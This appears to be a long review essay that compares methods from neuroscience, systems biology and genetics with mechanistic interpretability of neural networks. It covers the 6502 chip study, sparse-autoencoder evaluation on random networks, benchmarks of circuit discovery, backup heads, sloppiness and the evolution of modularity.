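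Neuroscientists often describe a neuron by its tuning curve, which relates its firing rate to a property of a stimulus. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors showed strong tuning, but none of the five examples they presented was directly involved in setting the brightness. The tuning probably arose because switching and brightness both changed from one stage of the game to the next.

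The wiring diagram was more informative. An algorithm sorted the transistors around three registers by their connections. It found one group that stores information in time with the chip's clock and another that controls the registers' access to a shared line. These groups are real, but they don't explain how the chip computes. Jonas and Kording also averaged the activity within each region and tested whether one region's past activity helped predict another's activity. This correctly indicated that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

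Finally, they compressed the activity of all 3,510 transistors into six patterns over time. If h₁(t) to h₆(t) are the patterns, the activity of transistor i is roughly

xᵢ(t) ≈ wᵢ₁h₁(t) + wᵢ₂h₂(t) + … + wᵢ₆h₆(t)

where no w or h is negative. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) rebuild activity in much the same way. Jonas and Kording compared the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern followed the clock, another followed the clock's opposite phase, and a third followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. The method thus recovered variables that the chip really uses, but not what the chip does with them.

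### What the chip can teach about brains and networks

A small team designed the 6502 in a few years, whereas brains evolved, and their neurons are noisy, varied and far more densely connected than the chip's transistors. Jonas and Kording accept these differences but argue that most of them make the chip easier to analyse. It has one type of transistor and behaves the same way every time, and researchers can change anything in it. This reply holds for most of their methods, but less well for averaging over a region, which works best when many units do similar jobs. That may be more common in brains than on the chip, where damage to any one of 1,560 transistors stops every game.

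The choice of experiments matters more. Starting a game involves many operations at once, so a failure is hard to trace to any one of them. Jonas and Kording point out that damaging transistors would have been far more informative if they had controlled which instructions the chip was executing. If the chip had been running only additions, for example, the damage would have revealed its adder. They also note that someone who already suspected that processors contain adders could have looked for one.

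The correct account of the chip also explains it through its components, so the experiment is evidence against removing and correlating parts without a hypothesis, not against explaining a system through its parts. Interpretability researchers have already done better. Nanda and colleagues studied a network that only adds, and Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 on only one sentence pattern.

Even well-chosen interventions have limits. The Transmitter's *Trading places*, an essay on what neuroscience and machine learning are borrowing from each other, notes that the number of interventions needed to understand a circuit completely can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A system of n parts has 2ⁿ possible sets of parts to remove, which is more than a trillion for 40 parts. Circuits with few interacting parts need far fewer interventions than this worst case. The essay also describes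 localisation illusions, in which an intervention appears to tie a function to one part of a network even though changes elsewhere can alter the same behaviour.

### Explanations of untrained networks

A network with random weights is a useful control because it has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used such networks to test a common way of judging SAEs. An SAE has too many latents for people to describe by hand, so researchers show a language model the passages that activate a latent most and ask it for a description. They then give a model the description and new passages with certain words marked, and ask whether the marked words are the ones that activate the latent. The usual score is the chance that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one,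 so guessing gives 0.5.

Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the Pythia language models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. As a further control, they replaced each word's input with fresh noise every time the word appeared, so that no latent could track a word. Descriptions of the latents scored close to chance in that control, but the scores for the networks with random weights were often similar to those for the trained ones. In the largest model, the two sets of scores overlapped.

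One latent in a random network responded most strongly to "Stark", as in Starkville, the company Stark Raving Solutions and the film character Tony Stark. The language model described it as detecting nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something. Another latent responded to "papers", and its description mentioned that word. The second description is accurate, but it is not evidence of anything learned in training, because the network had not been trained.

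Random networks can have such latents because they still receive the same input for every occurrence of a word. Suppose that the input x is a sum of a few directions, written x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z lists their strengths. A layer that multiplies x by a random table of weights W produces

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the strengths are the same and most are still zero, so an SAE can find sparse structure that comes from the text. Nonlinear functions complicate this argument. Experiments by Heap and colleagues on simplified data suggest that random networks may even make activity sparser, but they don't establish whether this effect or the sparsity from the text matters more in language models.

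A different measurement did distinguish the trained networks from the random ones. For each latent, Heap and colleagues calculated the fraction of its activity that fell on each distinct word or word fragment, then the entropy of those fractions, the same measure that Ahnert and Fink used for gene circuits. A latent that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to four words has an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained networks, as one would expect if latents there respond to broader meanings, but tended to stay lower in the random ones. Some latents in the trained model had both high entropy and accurate descriptions.

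The study shows that a high average score for descriptions is poor evidence that an SAE has found what a network learned. It covers one family of models, and it doesn't rule out that SAEs find some structure produced by training. Other researchers found that SAEs extract much more meaningful structure from a trained chess-playing network than from a random one, which agrees with what Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2.

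### Networks with a known circuit

Random networks can expose false findings, but to learn what a method misses, researchers need a network whose circuit they already know. One way to build such a network is to write the algorithm first. RASP is a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, the design behind most language models. The tool Tracr compiles a RASP program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers know what every part does.

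Compiled weights look different from trained ones, so *InterpBench* (2024) uses the compiled network as a template for training a new one. The training rewards the new network for responding as the template does when an intermediate value is swapped for the one from another input, and penalises any influence from parts outside the intended circuit. This produced 86 small transformers with known circuits and more natural weights.

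In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) used 15 of these and one new network to compare five existing methods with two of their own. The better of the two new methods had a median score of 0.950, which is roughly the chance that a connection in the true circuit ranks above one outside it. But the median circuit contains only 5.7 per cent of a network's connections, so a method can score highly and still make many errors.

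If 60 of 1,000 connections are in the circuit, a method might rank 30 of them first, then 94 false ones, then the other 30 true ones. Half the true connections outrank every false one, and the other half outrank 90 per cent of the false ones, so the method scores 0.95. But only 30 of its top 60 connections are in the circuit.

Tan and colleagues also limited each method to a circuit no larger than the true one. Precision is the share of the connections a method chose that belong to the true circuit, and recall is the share of the true circuit's connections that the method chose. The values are medians over the 16 networks.

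| Method | How it chooses connections | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Removes those that barely affect the output | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| EAP | Estimates each one's effect from gradients | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| EAP-IG | Averages gradients over several points | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Subnetwork Probing (connections) | Trains a mask that preserves behaviour | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Subnetwork Probing (nodes) | Does the same for whole components | 0.50 | 0.36 |
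| Graph Circuit Learning (new) | Learns from other networks with known circuits | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Adapted PGExplainer (new) | Trains a small network to score connections | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Random choice would give a precision of about 0.06, so all the methods find real information. But they typically miss between two fifths and two thirds of the circuit, even though the networks are tiny and each does only one thing. *InterpBench* describes its collection as a worst-case test, on the reasoning that a method that fails on these networks will not give faithful results for the most advanced models.

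The connection-level version of Subnetwork Probing preserved the network's behaviour much better than Graph Circuit Learning did, scoring 0.95 against 0.82, but found about the same share of the true connections. A circuit can therefore pass a faithfulness test, like the one Wang and colleagues applied to GPT-2, and still include some wrong connections.

Redundancy is one likely source of errors. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the effects of disabling two connections separately, and δ₁₂ is the effect of disabling both, then their interaction is

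I = δ₁₂ − δ₁ − δ₂

Suppose either connection can do the job alone. Disabling only one changes nothing, but disabling both lowers performance by 10 points, so I = −10. A method that tests each connection separately would discard both. Graph Circuit Learning can combine information about related connections. When Tan and colleagues prevented this, its recall fell from 0.46 to 0.30.

It is uncertain how far such results apply to ordinary language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) raises this doubt, though it also reports that no single method and setting finds the whole published circuit for the sentence task in GPT-2. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) got a more encouraging result when they reversed the process. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, they rewrote small trained transformers as RASP programs, then searched for a short part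 of the program that was sufficient for the task. They often found a simple one when the network worked on inputs longer than those it had trained on. RASP provides a description of these networks close to the formal language Lazebnik wanted, but so far only for small models and artificial tasks.

### From a finding to a mechanism

Many of these errors come from treating one kind of evidence as if it were another. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose principles for avoiding this, based on similar mistakes in neuroscience. They first argue that every finding depends partly on how researchers measured it, as the scores for latents in random networks illustrate. They also argue that researchers should treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, scientists could still read out what task an animal was doing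 after excluding every neuron that responded selectively to it, so a search for selective neurons would have missed much of the information.

Information that researchers can read out of a system may also play no part in its behaviour. They can detect the category of a picture in many parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people will categorise it. Language models encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require. To show that a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to change that information and check that later steps change as expected.

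Silencing a part of a system can show that the part matters, but not what it does. Temporarily silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, yet a bird with permanent damage to the same region recovers. The sudden silencing also disturbs other regions, so its effect doesn't reveal what the silenced region normally does. The backup heads in GPT-2 make ablations similarly hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation a part supposedly performs and predicting which quantities should change and which should not.

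To find how the parts work together, researchers have to combine interventions. When researchers briefly silenced one side of a mouse's brain region for planning movements, that side's activity soon returned to the planned pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not return in time. This showed that each side could hold the plan and restore it in the other, which no experiment on one side alone could have shown. The last step is to check what stays the same across conditions and, if necessary, choose a different unit of analysis. In neural networks, an algorithm may be more stable than the attention heads that carry it out, and a subspace may be more stable than the latents within it.

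These principles would have prevented the mistaken inference that there was a Donkey Kong transistor, and the finch and mouse experiments show that neuroscientists can apply them to real brains. Hu and colleagues do not test whether researchers who follow the principles explain networks more accurately than those who don't. Researchers could run that test on the 6502 and the networks with known circuits.

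## Measurements across parameters: robust behaviour and widely spread causes

Removing a part is a crude way to change a system. Researchers can also strengthen or weaken a part by degrees and see which aspects of the system's behaviour change. Biologists began doing this widely around 2000, as they shifted their focus from single molecules to whole networks, an approach that became known as systems biology.

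By then biologists had the complete DNA sequences of *E. coli* and yeast, and a draft of the human sequence followed in 2001. New instruments could measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, but Lazebnik and others felt that facts were accumulating faster than understanding. A list of parts and connections doesn't include the amount of each protein or the speed of each reaction. Systems biologists wrote equations for whole networks and asked how much the networks' behaviour depends on those quantities. The equations still describe components and their interactions, so systems biology did not reject component-level explanation.

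### How bacteria adapt

An early success concerned chemotaxis, the way *E. coli* finds food. Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway* explains that a bacterium is too small to compare concentrations at two places, so it compares them over time. It swims for about a second, tumbles for a tenth of a second, and sets off in a random new direction. If the concentration of an attractant is rising, it tumbles less often and so drifts towards the source. Whenever the concentration stops changing, the tumbling rate returns to its usual level. Biologists call this exact adaptation, and it lets chemotaxis work over a hundred-thousandfold range of concentrations.

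The parts of the system were already known. Receptors on the cell's surface are either active or inactive, and active ones trigger tumbling through a chain of proteins. Attractant makes receptors less likely to be active. The enzyme CheR adds methyl groups, small chemical tags that make receptors more likely to be active, and the enzyme CheB removes them. Extra methyl groups can therefore offset the effect of the attractant. In earlier models, the two effects cancelled exactly only if the reaction rates were finely tuned.

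Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, proposed a mechanism that needs no tuning. Suppose that CheR always works at its top speed, V_R, and that CheB acts only on active receptors. If M is the amount of methylation and A the concentration of active receptors, then

dM/dt = V_R − V_B A/(K + A)

Here V_B is CheB's top speed, which must be greater than V_R, and K is the value of A at which CheB reaches half that speed. In the steady state the two rates are equal, so V_R(K + A) = V_B A, and

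A* = K V_R/(V_B − V_R)

The attractant's concentration does not appear in this formula. With K = 1, V_R = 1 and V_B = 3, the steady activity is 0.5. If attractant suddenly halves the activity to 0.25, CheB removes methyl groups at a rate of 0.6 while CheR still adds them at a rate of 1, so methylation builds up until the activity is back at 0.5. A cell with 50 per cent more CheR would have a steady activity of 1 but would also return exactly to that level.

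Barkai and Leibler also simulated a fuller model, with several methylation sites on each receptor, and randomly changed all its rates and concentrations by a factor of two. More than 80 per cent of the altered models still came within 15 per cent of perfect adaptation, though the time they took to adapt varied widely.

Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) tested the prediction in living bacteria by controlling how much CheR the cells made. In the data that Biocircuits reproduces, CheR ranged from 0.4 to 5.7 times its normal level. As CheR increased, the adaptation time fell from 22 minutes to 1 minute, and the steady tumbling rate rose from 0.19 to 0.65 per second. The precision of adaptation, which is 1 when the tumbling rate returns exactly to its previous level, stayed between 0.82 and 1.16 with no clear trend. Bacteria with no CheR did not tumble. A standard removal experiment would have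 produced only this last result, showing that tumbling requires CheR but not that adaptation is precise at many other CheR levels.

### A principle or a good mechanism?

Engineers call this arrangement integral feedback. The level of methylation reflects the sum of past departures from the target activity, so it stops changing only when activity is back at the target. *Bacillus subtilis*, a bacterium with a differently organised chemotaxis network, uses a similar strategy, according to *Design and Diversity in Bacterial Chemotaxis*. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* reports that the robustness depends only on the feedback, not on other parts of the pathway such as the motor. Integral feedback looks like a higher-level principle, since it covers different mechanisms and, like renormalization, identifies details that researchers can ignore.

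The feedback principle applies to *E. coli* only because of specific facts about the molecules. CheR has to work at full speed, which is plausible because there is only about one CheR molecule for every twenty receptor complexes. CheB has to act only on active receptors, because otherwise the attractant's concentration would reappear in the formula. *The adaptation property in non-equilibrium chemical systems* (2026) describes an earlier model of adaptation that lacks this robustness. The feedback principle alone does not explain why the bacterium responds differently to two attractants, aspartate and serine. *Chemotaxis in Escherichia coli* (Hansen, Endres and Wingreen, 2008) accounts for the difference with a more detailed molecular model, in which an enzyme attached to one receptor also acts on its neighbours, in groups of five to seven receptor pairs.

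Exact adaptation is therefore a rule that follows from a mechanism. Biologists had to know the mechanism before they could ask which of its features matter and so find the rule.

### Self-repair in language models

Trained networks also tolerate damage. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and others removed attention layers from a language model while it recalled facts, and found that another attention layer's effect grew to compensate. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda then measured this self-repair for single attention heads in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They found it for many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B and for heads in models of other sizes and families, but the compensation was imperfect.

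The resemblance to chemotaxis is limited. Protein levels differ from one bacterium to the next, so natural selection would have favoured a mechanism that copes with the differences. A language model never loses a layer in normal use, so its ability to compensate for a missing one looks like a waste of parameters. A single pass through the network also has no feedback, and later parts only respond to the output of earlier ones.

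In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) returned to the circuit GPT-2 Small uses to complete the sentence about John and Mary, where backup heads take over if the main name-movers are disabled. Removing the three main name-movers and eight known backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Gong and colleagues proved that measurements of single parts in an intact model can fail to distinguish a completely dormant backup from a part that does nothing. They therefore ablated every other head twice, once with the name-movers present and once without them, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. Backups outranked other heads 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. Their method requires researchers to know the main heads already.

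Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that backups do not switch on at all. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found that one or two neurons in each model accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the effect on the answer. They then varied the signal from these neurons. A dose d of 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes the information about the answer, and −1 replaces it with the signal for the opposite answer. For most of the later components they examined, the contribution E to the right answer was close to a straight line:

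E(d) = b + gd

Suppose that b = 3 and g = −3. The component follows the same rule throughout, but it looks like a backup that has switched on because it contributes nothing in the intact model and 3 when the signal is gone. An intermediate dose can distinguish the two explanations. At d = ½, the line gives 1.5, whereas a switch not yet triggered would still give 0.

Ahmad and colleagues found a reliable slope in 68 of 81 components. Fifty-two opposed the main neurons' signal and 16 reinforced it. These proportions may not be typical, because the researchers chose components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well. In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test also fitted the rule. A fixed response is therefore the better explanation for most of these components, although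 the tests do not rule out a gentle curve.

On either account, ablating one part measures that part's contribution combined with the response of everything after it. Researchers can separate the two by varying the dose, as Alon and colleagues did with CheR, or by ablating parts together.

### Sloppy models

Most biochemical models have many parameters that nobody has measured. In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007), Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues asked how much that matters.

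Suppose a cell makes a protein at rate a and loses a fraction b of it per hour. The steady amount is a/b. Doubling a doubles this amount, and so does halving b, but doubling both leaves it unchanged. If a biologist measures only the steady amount, a/b is a stiff combination of parameters, meaning that the measured behaviour is sensitive to it. The product ab is sloppy, meaning that it can change without affecting the behaviour as long as a/b stays fixed. Changing a and b one at a time would suggest that both matter, but wouldn't reveal that the steady amount depends only on their ratio.

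In a larger model, small changes in the parameters alter the behaviour by roughly

½(h₁x₁² + h₂x₂² + h₃x₃² + …)

where each x is the size of a step along one combination of parameters, and h is the behaviour's sensitivity to that combination. If h₁ is a million times h₂, a step along the second combination has to be a thousand times longer to have the same effect.

Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated these sensitivities for 17 published models of processes such as cell division and daily rhythms. In all but one model, the largest sensitivity was more than a million times the smallest. The other sensitivities were spread fairly evenly between them on a logarithmic scale, with no gap separating important combinations from unimportant ones. The stiff combinations usually included many parameters, so a biologist cannot assume that only a few parameters in a sloppy model matter.

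One model of how rat cells respond to growth factors had 48 parameters. Fitting them all together to 68 data points left every parameter uncertain by more than a factor of 50, yet the model made precise predictions, some of which experiments confirmed. To predict one protein's activity equally well by measuring parameters directly, biologists would have to measure 24 of them to within 25 per cent. Having only a rough estimate for any one of about 18 of those 24 would make the prediction useless.

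This is a strong argument against predicting from separately measured parts, but a weaker one against mechanisms, because the model that predicted so well was itself a list of reactions between named molecules. Gutenkunst and colleagues warn that a model can fit and still be significantly wrong, for instance if it uses one pathway to reproduce the effects of two in the cell. Sloppiness also depends on the data, since experiments designed to isolate each reaction would not produce it.

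### Flat directions and training paths

The weights of a neural network show a similar pattern. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) reports all the sensitivities, here curvatures of the loss, for small trained networks with 4,611 weights. One way to count how many directions matter is

(h₁ + h₂ + …)² / (h₁² + h₂² + …)

which gives 23 if 23 curvatures are equal and the rest are zero. The average over five networks was 23.2. But the remaining curvatures declined smoothly over nine orders of magnitude, as in the biochemical models, so the number of "flat" directions depends on where the researcher draws the line.

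Flat directions can be useful for training. Minhak Song and others tested this in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (2025). The loss stopped falling when they restricted training steps to the few steepest directions, but training worked about as well as before when they removed those directions from the steps instead.

The predictions that networks make during training are also low-dimensional. *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023) compares networks of different designs and sizes, trained by different methods. A network's predictions on all the examples form a list of a million to a hundred million numbers, but during training all the networks stayed close to the same low-dimensional surface. *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025) uses simpler linear networks to argue that this is caused by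 the task, not by any lack of flexibility in the networks. These results are encouraging for a higher-level theory of learning, but they provide little information about circuits, because networks can make the same predictions in different ways.

Setting one weight to zero moves a network along a mixture of steep and flat directions of the loss, and the step may be too large for the local curvature to predict its effect. Even if the loss hardly changes, the weight may still belong to a combination that matters. Researchers would have to change several weights together to check.

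### Height and the omnigenic model

Some human traits have causes spread over much of the genome. In 1918 the statistician Ronald Fisher showed that many genes with small effects would produce a smooth, bell-shaped distribution of heights. Geneticists still expected a manageable number of genes for most traits. In 1999 one group estimated that at least 15 sites in the genome contribute to autism, which seemed high at the time (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017, *An expanded view of complex traits*).

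Since about 2006 geneticists have used genome-wide association studies to test whether common DNA variants, usually differences of one letter, correlate with a trait. A 2014 study of height found 697 sites that together explained 16 per cent of the variation. Boyle and colleagues estimated that more than 100,000 variants affect height. The median variant was associated with a height difference of 0.14 millimetres, compared with 1.43 millimetres for variants that passed the usual statistical test.

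The contribution of one variant to the variance of a trait is

2p(1 − p)β²

where p is its frequency and β its effect per copy. A variant with a frequency of one half and an effect of 1.43 millimetres contributes about 1 square millimetre. The variance of height among adults of one sex is around 4,200 square millimetres, so such a variant explains about one part in 4,000. One with a tenth of the effect explains a hundredth as much.

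Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, later studied 5.4 million people and identified 12,111 variants. These explain 40 per cent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, nearly all that common variants can explain, but only 10 to 20 per cent in other groups. One likely reason is that many are markers inherited along with the variants that affect height, and how often the two are inherited together differs between populations.

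To explain such results, Boyle and colleagues proposed the omnigenic model, in which a modest number of core genes affect a trait directly. Gene networks are so densely connected that almost every other gene active in the relevant cells slightly affects some core gene. These other genes, called peripheral genes, are so numerous that together they explain most of the inherited variation in the trait. If ten core genes each explained 1 per cent of the variation, and 10,000 peripheral genes each explained 0.009 per cent, the peripheral genes would account for 90 per cent of it. Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019) formalised the model in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*.

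There is evidence for both kinds of gene. Rare variants that strongly raise the risk of schizophrenia are concentrated in genes for connections between neurons, whereas common variants with weak effects are spread across genes active in the brain, most of which are also active elsewhere. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* shows that even the level of urate in the blood, a much simpler trait than height, is affected by a huge number of variants alongside recognisable core genes. But *Implementing Core Genes and an Omnigenic Model for Behaviour Traits Prediction* reports that critics think the model oversimplifies complex traits and that geneticists should not look only for core genes. Boyle and colleagues allow that the difference between core and peripheral genes may be one of degree, which makes the model harder to test. The height map also counts against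 the most sweeping version of the model, because the 12,111 variants are clustered in about 21 per cent of the genome and the densest clusters tend to lie near genes with a relevant function.

These studies measure differences between people, not how a body grows. A gene that everyone needs for bone growth explains no variation in height if everyone has the same version. The causes of variation in height can therefore be widely spread even if the mechanism of growth is compact.

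Ota, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Causal modeling of gene effects from regulators to programs to traits*, found a way to connect the two. They used an experiment in which other researchers had turned down thousands of genes in a line of leukaemia cells, one gene per cell, and recorded the activity of the other genes. They combined this with data on people who carry broken copies of the same genes. Genes that raise the activity of a haemoglobin gene in the cells also tended to raise the amount of haemoglobin per red blood cell in people. Of the ten genes with the largest effects in people, seven had a detectable effect on the haemoglobin gene, all in the predicted direction. They could not map all the interactions, so they grouped the genes into 60 programmes that rise and fall together, and traced effects through the programmes.

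### Many small contributions in a network

The causes of a language model's behaviour are sometimes much more concentrated than the genetic causes of height. In Ahmad's experiments, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on a true-or-false answer. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) examines several behaviours that are instead distributed across attention heads, including attention to the previous word or word fragment. It breaks the weights into smaller components that don't have to match individual heads.

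If a thousand parts each supply 0.1 per cent of a behaviour, ablating any one of them barely changes the behaviour. A method such as ACDC, which discards connections that hardly affect the output, could discard all thousand. Researchers can check whether contributions are this widely spread by removing random groups of parts. If removing each group of 500 eliminates about half the behaviour, the contributions are widely spread, whereas large differences between groups suggest that a few parts dominate. They would have to repeat the test with several group sizes, because backup parts can compensate for a loss until many parts are gone.

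Geneticists needed millions of people to detect such small effects, but interpretability researchers can measure them exactly in one network. They would still have to explain why a thousand small effects add up to one behaviour. Ota and colleagues could begin to do this for blood because they had data on how each gene affects both the other genes and the trait. The equivalent for a network is to record how each ablation changes later activations as well as the output, then test whether parts with similar effects work together.

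## Selection and training experiments: when do networks become modular?

Explaining a system part by part is much easier if its parts form groups that barely affect one another. If 40 parts all interact, for example, testing every combination of removals takes more than a trillion (2⁴⁰) experiments. If they form four independent groups of ten, researchers can test each group separately, which takes only 4,096 (4 × 2¹⁰). Biologists call such a network modular and have evolved networks on computers to find out when modularity appears. Interpretability researchers have looked for modules in trained networks and tried to produce them deliberately.

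### Weak links and reused parts

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room will be about equally warm within hours, but the rooms will take days to even out. At first, each room behaves almost independently of the others. After that, one thermometer per room is enough to track the building's temperatures, because a room affects its neighbours only through its average temperature.

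Near-decomposability thus supports both kinds of explanation. A scientist can study the inside of one room by itself, or treat whole rooms as units and ignore the cubicles.

Simon also gave a reason to expect such systems in nature. In his example, two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts, and any unfinished assembly falls apart when the telephone rings. The first builds each watch in a single run, while the second makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten of those into a watch. If the chance of an interruption is 1 per cent each time a part is added, the first watchmaker takes thousands of times as long. Evolution should likewise reach complex forms sooner if the intermediate stages are stable. But Simon admitted that the world might instead look modular because people fail to notice or understand the systems that aren't.

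François Jacob's *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977) gave a less orderly picture, comparing natural selection to a tinkerer who makes something workable out of whatever is lying around. An engineer, by contrast, works from a plan with materials made for the purpose. Lungs, for example, began as pouches in the gullets of fish that swallowed air in stagnant pools. Blood clotting, inflammation and one of the body's immune defences each depend on a chain of about ten proteins, in which one protein cuts the next. Fragments from one chain can act in another, so a biologist who studied clotting alone would miss some of what its proteins do.

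Reuse can therefore make a system easier to explain when the same part does the same job in many places, but it can also make explanation harder by linking systems that would otherwise be separate.

### A score for modularity

The usual measure of modularity, Q, compares the connections inside modules with the number expected by chance. For a network with L connections, divided into modules,

Q = the sum over modules of [l/L − (d/2L)²]

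Here l is the number of connections inside a module, and d is the number of connection ends attached to the module's nodes. The first term is the share of all connections that lie inside the module, and the second is the share expected if the same ends were joined at random.

Take two triangles joined by a single edge. There are seven connections, three inside each triangle, and each triangle has seven of the fourteen ends. So

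Q = 2 × [3/7 − (7/14)²] = 0.36

Treating the whole network as one module gives Q = 0. Researchers usually don't know the modules in advance, so they use an algorithm to search for the division with the highest Q.

That search can find apparent modules in random networks, especially sparse ones. In *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, Espinosa-Soto (2018) generated random networks of ten nodes. The best Q averaged 0.28 for those with 20 connections and 0.14 for those with 50. A fairer measure is the z-score, also used for network motifs, which gives the number of standard deviations between a network's Q and the average for its random counterparts. Espinosa-Soto calculated it for twelve gene networks that guide development in plants and animals. All twelve were more modular than their random counterparts, but six by less than two standard deviations. The network for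 maturing B cells, a type of immune cell, had a Q of 0.38, compared with 0.37 expected by chance.

### Changing goals

Simulated evolution usually produces non-modular networks. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* explains that non-modular solutions are far more numerous than modular ones and usually perform better. Even a population that starts modular soon loses its modules, because there is almost always some new link between modules that would improve performance.

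In 2005 Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found a way to prevent this. They evolved circuits of simple logic gates with a genetic algorithm, which starts from a population of random circuits and scores each by how often it gives the right output. The better circuits leave more copies, with random changes to their wiring, and the process repeats for thousands of generations. One goal was

(x XOR y) AND (z XOR w)

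where XOR again means "exactly one of the two". When this goal stayed fixed, the circuits learned the task but were not modular.

Kashtan and Alon then switched every 20 generations between this goal and

(x XOR y) OR (z XOR w)

Both goals contain the same two XOR subproblems and differ only in how they combine the answers. The circuits became much more modular, with one module for each XOR and a third part that combined them. When the goal switched, only the combining part had to change, so the population adapted within a few generations. The modularity declined when the goal stopped changing.

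This result explains why modules are useful, but only in environments that change in the right way. *Introduction*, an AI Alignment Forum post on modularity, objects that the papers proposing this idea never properly define a modular change. Without a definition, it is hard to predict which real environments or training datasets should produce modules.

### A cost for connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, produced modules without changing the goal. Their networks received eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and had to detect whether both halves contained an object. In one set of runs, selection depended only on accuracy. In the other, it also favoured networks with short connections, though connection length counted only a quarter of the time.

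After 25,000 generations, the median Q was 0.42 with the cost and 0.18 without it. The most modular division put the left and right inputs into different modules in 56 per cent of the runs with the cost and in none of the runs without it. The networks with the cost also had a higher median accuracy, 100 per cent compared with 98 per cent. When the goal changed to finding an object in either half, they adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for the other networks.

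Clune and colleagues also tried alternating goals on this task. Without a connection cost, alternation at best produced about as much modularity as the cost alone, and it worked less well when the goal changed slowly. Combining the two worked better than either alone. In a follow-up, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015), networks with a connection cost evolved modules within modules, like the cubicles in Simon's rooms. Networks without the cost did not, even when the task was hierarchical.

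Part of the difference in Q may have arisen because the connection cost leaves fewer connections, and sparse networks score higher anyway. The separation of left and right inputs is better evidence, since it matches the two halves of the problem. The connection cost also raised Q on a task that required information from all eight pixels and had no separate subproblems, so finding a cluster in a network does not establish that the cluster performs a subtask.

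Espinosa-Soto used simulated networks of ten genes to test whether sparseness alone explains modularity. Selection first favoured networks that reached one stable pattern of gene activity, then required them to reach a second pattern as well from different starting conditions. Five genes had to be in the same state in both patterns, and the other five had to change. Links between the two groups were harmful because a gene that must stay the same can't depend mainly on genes that change. After selection for both patterns, the normalised score for the division into these two groups rose from −0.14 to 2.57.

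Modularity also rose, from 0.07 to 1.29, in networks with more than three times as many connections as the sparsest ones. Making networks sparser while selecting for only one pattern did not increase modularity beyond what chance would produce. Espinosa-Soto concluded that sparseness is neither necessary nor sufficient for modularity but strengthens other forces that produce it. That is compatible with the pixel experiment, where the task already had two halves. The divided task was not enough by itself either, because networks selected only for accuracy did not become modular.

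### Modules in real organisms

The best-known test in nature of the theory that changing goals make networks modular used metabolic networks, in which chemical reactions link the substances in a cell. In *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007) sorted 117 species by how variable their habitats were. Species from more variable habitats had more modular networks, as the theory predicted.

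Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, repeated the analysis for 115 bacteria. With an early version of the reaction database, the correlation between habitat variability and modularity was 0.31, which agreed with the original result. With a newer version, it was −0.03. The update added about 62 per cent more links to the typical network. In bacteria from variable habitats, more of the new links joined substances already in the network, which seems to have made the modules less distinct.

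The original correlation was therefore probably an artefact of missing data. Takemoto cautions that this doesn't entirely rule out an effect of habitat, partly because the six habitat categories are crude. *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures* points out that even if the correlation is real, modularity could be the cause, if modular species adapt more easily and so spread to more habitats.

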